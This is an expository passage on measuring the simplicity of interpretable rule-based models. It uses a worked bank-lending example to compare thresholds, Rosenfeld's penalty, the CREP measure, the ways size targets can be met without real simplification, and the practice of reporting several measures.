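If an officer who refuses a model really won't use it, higher accuracy can't make up for the refusal. The bank could then treat the threshold as a cut-off, discarding every model above it and choosing the most accurate of the rest. Many learning programs already work this way. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a method that finds the best rule set whose total complexity is below a fixed limit. Similarly, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues cap clinical checklists at six rules. In both cases, the designer chooses the limit. No score published in 2025 or 2026 appears to use a threshold from a survey of users.

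A cut-off also treats the threshold as more precise than it is. The survey included only ten officers, so the true limit could easily be a few conditions higher or lower. With a cut-off of 12 conditions, a model with 13 fails even if the extra condition corrects many decisions.

*Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rosenfeld, 2021) proposes reducing a model's performance score by a fixed amount for each rule above a threshold c, a number of rules that users can handle without difficulty.

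- Adjusted performance = performance − λ × (number of rules − c), with no penalty for models of up to c rules

By default, c is 1, so with λ at 0.005, a model with five rules loses 0.02. If c is 5, it loses nothing. Rosenfeld applies the same formula to the number of features and suggests that c could be around 7 for both rules and features, citing Miller's paper on memory, but says this needs further study.

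The bank can apply this to models A and B. If the baseline is wrong for 30 of 100 applicants, A is right for 88 and B for 97, so B makes 9 more correct decisions and has 9 more rules. With λ at 0.005, B scores higher, at 0.90 to A's 0.86. With λ at 0.02, A scores higher, at 0.78 to B's 0.69. The scores are equal at 0.01, where each additional rule has to correct one more decision per 100.

This makes λ easier to discuss with officers than the weights in an average. The bank can ask how many more correct decisions would justify another rule, which is close to the survey question about a 5-rule and a 12-rule policy. The threshold c matters less here than in the T formula. Raising c from 1 to 5 reduces both models' penalties by the same amount, so it can't change their order. Changing c can affect the order only if at least one model has fewer rules than the higher value of c.

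Rosenfeld's penalty grows by the same amount with each rule, much as reading time grew with each line in the alien experiments. Under the T formula with T at 12, going from 12 conditions to 24 lowers the simplicity score by 0.5, while going from 120 to 132 lowers it by less than 0.01, so a model that is already far too long is barely penalized for getting longer. Neither penalty's shape comes from data on what people accept, and a real acceptance curve might stay flat for a while and then drop steeply.

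Rosenfeld also proposes measures of stability and of the accuracy lost when a readable model replaces an opaque one. If an opaque model is right in 99.5% of cases and the best readable one in 95.5%, the opaque model is justified only if those 4 percentage points matter more than a full view of how the model decides. Rosenfeld wants such measures partly because researchers can design user studies, even unintentionally, to confirm what they hope to find. Yet Rosenfeld leaves λ and c to be set by user studies or theory. A formula may be free of that bias, but the choice of λ and c is arbitrary without evidence from users.

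### What equal totals hide

By Margot and Luta's measure, 100 rules with one condition each are as simple as one rule with 100 conditions, which they admit is debatable. An applicant who wants a reason would much prefer the short rules, because each gives a reason with a single condition. An auditor has to read 100 conditions either way, but with the short rules also has to check for conflicts between them.

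Other formulas give very different results on this example. Rosenfeld's penalty counts rules, so with c = 1 it subtracts nothing for the single long rule and 99 × λ for the 100 short ones. The fuzzy index by Alonso and Magdalena multiplies the complexities of the conditions within a rule. With three graded terms per feature, it would make the single long rule about 10²⁰ times as complex as the 100 short ones. The experiments on reading speed can't show which formula is right, since they didn't vary rule length.

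A total can also mean different things in different kinds of model. In a rule list, such as the bank's, a line makes sense only together with the lines above it, so its printed length understates how much a reader has to take in.

Yang and van Leeuwen (2024) argue in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* that many unordered rule sets have the same problem in a less visible form. When two rules conflict, the program often follows the one with the better record on past cases. The other rule then applies only if no higher-ranked rule does, and the printed model may not show the ranking. Yang and van Leeuwen designed their own rule sets so that each rule applies exactly as written. If a case meets two rules, the program bases its prediction on all past cases that met at least one of them.

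A threshold of 12 conditions, taken from a survey about self-contained rules, would therefore be too high for a rule list, at least for people who have to explain single decisions. It may also be wrong for other readers or tasks. For example, officers who look up one rule at a time might accept a total that auditors would refuse.

### Counting the conditions behind an average decision

*Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) proposes a measure called Complexity of Rules with Empirical Probability (CREP), which accounts for some of these differences.

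- CREP = the sum, over all rules, of the number of conditions × the share of past cases that the rule covers

How to count conditions depends on the type of model. In a tree, the count is the length of the path. In a rule list, it is the number of conditions in a line plus those in every line above it. In an unordered set, it is the number of conditions in the rule itself, except for a final "otherwise" rule, where it is the number of conditions in all the other rules.

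For the bank's tree and its 100 invented applicants, CREP is 2.35, the same as the average number of tests per applicant. For the rule list, suppose the first line decides 40 cases, the second 20, the third 15 and the default 25.

| Line of the list | Conditions counted | Share of applicants | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment: refuse | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| High income, low debt: approve | 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
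| Five or more years in work, debt below 20,000: approve | 5 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Otherwise: refuse | 5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The list's CREP is 3.0, so the tree counts as simpler by this measure. But the tree's total rule length is more than three times the list's (18 conditions against 5). CREP is closer to what an officer needs to justify an average decision, while total rule length is closer to what an auditor has to read.

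CREP probably overstates the work of reading a list. An officer who sees that an applicant's income is too low can skip the rest of that line, but CREP counts every condition in it. For an unordered set, CREP counts only the rule that applies and ignores the effort of finding it. It also gives little weight to rules for rare cases, so the 2024 paper adds a version that averages over the possible answers, to make the rules for a rare answer count as much as those for a common one. But the formula printed in the preprint seems only to divide CREP by the number of answers. To work as intended, it would have to calculate, for each answer, each rule's share of the cases with that answer.

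The paper compares five learning methods, each tuned for accuracy and a small number of rules, on ten datasets. RuleCOSI+, which produces rule lists, generally had the fewest rules but a high CREP. Re-RX with J48graft, which produces rules from trees, had slightly more rules than most of the others and a much lower CREP. The paper treats this as evidence that a small list can be hard to interpret. To support the measure, it gives two example datasets in which CREP matched the researchers' own view of the rules, but it reports no test with users. A threshold for CREP would therefore need its own survey, and officers would probably find "an average of 2.35 conditions per decision" harder to judge than a number of rules.

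### Meeting the target without becoming simpler

Once a designer turns a threshold into a target, a learning program can reach it in ways that don't help readers.

The easiest way to reduce the number of rules is to make them longer, which also lengthens explanations. When Yu and colleagues minimised the number of rules, explaining a decision took 5.1 conditions on average, against 3.3 when they minimised conditions (counting each rule's prediction as a condition). If a format allows "or", the bank could combine its two approval rules into one without removing any conditions.

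A limit on total conditions prevents this, but a program can still pack more into each condition. "Debt minus a quarter of income is below 5,000" is one condition that requires a calculation. "Risk class is 3" is shorter, but the reader learns nothing from it if another model assigns the class. Rosenfeld would count a combined feature as one only if users understand it as well as an ordinary feature. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) includes the complexity of each test in a rule's complexity, which would also help detect such packing. Both approaches require someone to judge how hard a test is, so they take more work than counting conditions.

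Average rule length is even easier to improve. The bank's three rules average two conditions each. Adding ten one-condition rules would lower the average to about 1.2 but raise the total number of conditions from 6 to 16.

A program can also write rules for one answer and leave the other as the default. Yu and colleagues point out that RIPPER does this. The bank could keep its two approval rules and replace the third with "otherwise, refuse", reducing the total from 6 conditions to 5. But under the old rules, the bank could explain many refusals with a single condition, the missed payment. It would now have to show a refused applicant why neither approval rule applied.

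The smallest possible model has no conditions and gives everyone the same answer. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the program returned a model like this for more than 400 of the 1,024 training sets it finished under their strongest penalty on size. Such a model scores perfectly on any measure of size. A predictivity score would show the problem, but in an equally weighted average of predictivity, stability and simplicity, a model with no predictivity can still reach 0.67 if it is stable and small.

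### Reporting the measures separately

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by publishing several measures instead of one score. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a paper on a new learning method, reports the number of terms in each model and the share of terms that involve a single condition or feature. It interprets the two together because a model can consist almost entirely of simple terms and still be very long. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* reports the number of rules, the conditions per rule and the product of the two, so readers can easily spot when conditions have been packed into fewer rules.

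There is no standard list of measures to report. In *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2011) considered the total number of conditions more complete than the number of rules, since it reflects both the number and the length of the rules. They also listed properties that no count of conditions captures, such as whether rules contradict each other and how many apply at once, and regarded the choice of measure as an open problem. In a systematic review, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) write that the field still lacks agreement on how to evaluate explanations. An online catalogue from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists dozens of papers that measure size, using sums, averages, maximums and file size in bytes.

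This variety lets researchers choose the measure that makes their method look best, unless they commit to a set of measures before the comparison. Separate measures also often give no overall winner. Model A is smaller and model B is more accurate, so neither is better on every measure. Using separate measures fits the finding of the web poll on fuzzy rules that a single index would not be widely accepted, but the bank still has to choose a model.

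The bank could make that decision by plotting accuracy against policy size, as Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues did for their checklists, and adding the share of its officers who accept each size. A manager could then see that going from 6 rules to 15 brings 9 more correct decisions per 100 applicants, but that four of the seven officers who would use the shorter policy would not use the longer one.
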